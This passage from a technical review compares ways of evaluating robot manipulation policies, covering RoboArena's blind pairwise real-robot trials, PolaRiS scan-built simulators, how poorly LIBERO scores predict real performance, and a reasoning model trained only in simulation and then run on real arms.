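Real trials would be a better standard for judging simulators if they covered more places and tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads them over seven universities that have the same DROID robot setup. An evaluator arranges any scene, writes any instruction and runs two policies one after the other, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which was better.

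Turning these comparisons into a ranking requires a model of how policies win. The standard one, also used to rank chess players and chatbots, gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

A policy whose ability is 1 higher than another's beats it about 73% of the time. This calculation ignores differences between tasks, which matter because a task that is too hard for both policies provides little information about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore let the model sort comparisons into groups of different difficulty, and let each policy be better or worse than usual in each group. This improved the ranking.

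The researchers collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts, and ranked the policies by average progress. The ranking from pairwise comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

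The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the pairwise comparisons share scenes and some rollouts with the reference ranking, while the conventional test shares neither. The result is still a reason for caution about the usual practice of testing a policy on a few tasks in one laboratory. Tests on a real robot can still rank policies badly if the tasks are too few or too alike.

RoboArena can't replace perturbation tests, because evaluators change the scene, lighting and instruction together between comparisons. This makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

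### PolaRiS: simulators rebuilt from scans

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make simulators realistic enough for the newer policies. A user films a room for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a 3D scene made of many small coloured discs. The scene can be viewed from any angle, including from a camera on the robot's wrist. Another program generates 3D objects from photos, and an ordinary physics simulator handles contact and movement. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

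Realistic scenes alone were not enough to rank the policies accurately. To find out why, Jain and colleagues tested a policy in trials that were part real and part simulated. Success fell by about 25% when only the images were simulated, but did not fall when only the movement was. They therefore trained every policy briefly on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 scenes, to adapt it to the simulator's images. The test used none of these scenes or their objects. A few hundred training steps greatly improved the agreement between simulated and real results, but too many made it worse again.

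The PolaRiS paper compared simulated and real scores in six matched scenes, using 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts per policy in each. The average correlation was 0.9, and the lowest in any scene was 0.81. PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's average progress scores, which come from a much wider range of places and tasks.

These are the best results for a robot simulator here, but they rest on few policies. The appendix lists five trained models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.9 in one scene is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. The results agree in direction across all six scenes, which makes a fluke less likely, although the scenes share the same policies. All six tasks involve rigid objects, such as cups, blocks and a frying pan. Jain and colleagues say that PolaRiS can't replace real tests, partly because current simulators model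 soft objects and complicated contact poorly.

### LIBERO compared with real robots

Jain and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether LIBERO scores predict real performance. They fine-tuned the same policies on LIBERO's 90 short tasks and tested each in 4,500 simulated rollouts, more than most papers that use LIBERO run. They saved each policy at three points during fine-tuning and reported the LIBERO results that agreed best with the real ones, which biased the comparison in LIBERO's favour.

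LIBERO scores predicted real performance poorly. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% in simulation, but their performance on the real robot ranged from weak to strong.

Scores near the ceiling weaken a correlation because chance makes up more of the remaining differences. Let $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_R$ be the spread of the policies' true simulated and real scores, and $e_S$ and $e_R$ the typical sampling errors. The correlation that researchers measure is then roughly

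$$r_{\text{measured}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\;\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2+e_S^2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+e_R^2}}$$

Suppose the true correlation is 0.9 and the real and simulated scores both have a spread of 20 points, with an error of 5 points in the real scores and 1 point in the simulated ones. The measured correlation will be about 0.87. If the policies improve until the simulated spread is 1 point and nothing else changes, the measured correlation drops to 0.62, and at half a point it drops to 0.39. Current models' scores are about this close together. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models on LIBERO, and all scored between 96.5% and 98.1%.

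More rollouts would reduce this problem, but they wouldn't have made LIBERO a good predictor in Jain and colleagues' test. With 4,500 rollouts, the sampling error is only about 0.4 points, small compared with a range of five points. The policies probably did differ slightly on LIBERO, but in ways that had little to do with how they differed on the real robot. One likely reason is that every policy was fine-tuned on LIBERO's tasks for 50,000 steps, which may have hidden differences in what they had learned from real data.

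The test includes only a handful of policies and uses the 90 short tasks instead of the four suites that most papers report. As with SIMPLER, including much weaker policies would probably strengthen the correlation.

A harder simulated test can separate models that score almost the same on LIBERO. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDGUIDE*, report LIBERO scores of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and 97.2% for VLA-JEPA. On the SIMPLER tasks for the second robot, OpenVLA-OFT scores 41.8% and VLA-JEPA 57.3%. But a wider gap between scores doesn't guarantee that they predict real performance better. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) warns that a SIMPLER score can't show whether a policy generalises or its training data closely resembles the test.

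### The perturbed versions remain untested

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of whether policies rank the same on LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-PRO or LIBERO-MOR as they do on real robots. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* says the ideal experiment would train all the policies on the same demonstrations and compare their benchmark ranking with their ranking on representative real tasks. It calls this impractical because nobody agrees on a set of real tasks and retraining every policy costs too much. A smaller version, with ten existing policies and one shared real setup, would still be informative.

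The wrong-object errors that Jiang and colleagues found and the forgetting that Zhu and colleagues studied both appear on real robots as well as in LIBERO. LIBERO can therefore reveal real weaknesses, but the evidence so far doesn't show that its rankings hold on real robots. In a home kitchen, a model with 90% on LIBERO-Plus might not beat one with 80%.

Many papers report both simulated and real scores, but usually only for a new method and a few alternatives. For example, *SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method of adjusting a policy's vision and actions to the policy's uncertainty helps in both settings. Such results are weak evidence that simulators predict real performance, because a method that worked in simulation but failed on the robot is less likely to be published.

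### A reasoning model that learned only in simulation

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model only in simulators and then ran it on real robot arms. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that accepts images and reasons in text, and trained it by reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations and a reward only for completing the task. At each step, the model receives the camera images, reasons about the task and outputs where the gripper should go next, and ordinary control software moves the arm.

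Training began on LIBERO and continued on two tasks from RoboDojo, a newer simulated benchmark. The researchers then ran three versions 30 times each on a real two-armed robot that had not appeared in training. They also tested all three on RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, with 120 tasks that none had trained on.

| Version | RoboLab | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before robot training | 5.4% | 0% |
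| After LIBERO | 22.1% | 23% |
| After LIBERO and RoboDojo | 37.3% | 60% |

This is good evidence that skills learned in a simulator can transfer to a real robot. A rise from 0 to 18 successes in 30 attempts is far too large to be due to chance. The skills may transfer partly because the model only chooses where the gripper should go, and the real robot's own software works out the joint movements.

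The table is much weaker evidence that simulated scores predict real ones. Its two columns have a correlation of 0.99, but this is based on only three points, all from successive versions of one model. The real tasks were also close to the last ones in training. In 20 of the 30 attempts the robot had to pick up an object, and in the other ten it had to push blocks into a row. The two RoboDojo tasks were called "general pickup" and "align blocks". The rise from 23% to 60% may therefore overstate how much the final stage of training would help with other real tasks. Tang and colleagues don't compare RoboDojo's ranking of different policies with their ranking on real robots, so it is still unknown how well RoboDojo predicts real performance.

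Tang and colleagues' results also show that the choice of simulated test can change which model scores higher. On LIBERO, π0.5 scores 96.9% and their model 74.4%, but on LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 scores 53.3% and their model 62.1%. That lead is uncertain, because the scores that Liang and colleagues list for π0.5 on the same four kinds of change average 58.6%. On RoboLab, their model scored 37.3% and another version of π0.5 scored 28.0%. Tang and colleagues didn't run π0.5 on their real robot, so it isn't known which model would do better there.
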